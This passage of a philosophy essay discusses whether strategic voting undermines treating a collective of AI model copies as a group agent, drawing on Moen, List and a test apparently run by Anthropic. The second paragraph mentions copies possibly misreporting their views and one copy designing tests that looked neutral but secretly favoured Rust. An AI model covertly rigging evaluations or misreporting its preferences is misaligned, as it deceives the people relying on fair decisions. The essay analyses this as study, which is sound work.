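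Moen (2021) objects in *Eliminating Group Agency* that members may not vote sincerely. Suppose the three copies vote on P and Q, and copy 2 cares only about preventing streaming. Copy 2 accepts P but can vote against it, so that P fails two to one. The group then rejects streaming, as it would have if it had voted on the conclusion, and we can explain the result only by looking at what copy 2 wanted. Moen concludes that we should drop group agents from our explanations and study how individuals interact.

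This objection applies better to some collectives of copies than to others. Moen assumes that voters know how the others will vote and care about some questions more than others. A developer can keep the ballots secret, and copies without conflicting instructions may have no reason to misreport their views. But copies may be good at guessing each other's votes, and the copy that looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust was trying to influence a collective decision in this way.

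Strategic voting also doesn't prevent a group from being an agent in List's sense. John and David's contract depends entirely on what each of them wants, and afterwards we can predict the pair's choices from one ranking. It can be useful to describe both the members and the group, much as a single trunk of Pando and the whole grove can each count as an individual. Which description predicts more can change over time. While the three copies in Anthropic's test were undoing each other's work, an observer had to know each copy's instructions to understand what was happening. Once they had agreed on a contest and Rust had won it, an observer could predict what all three would do from the single aim of moving the software to Rust.
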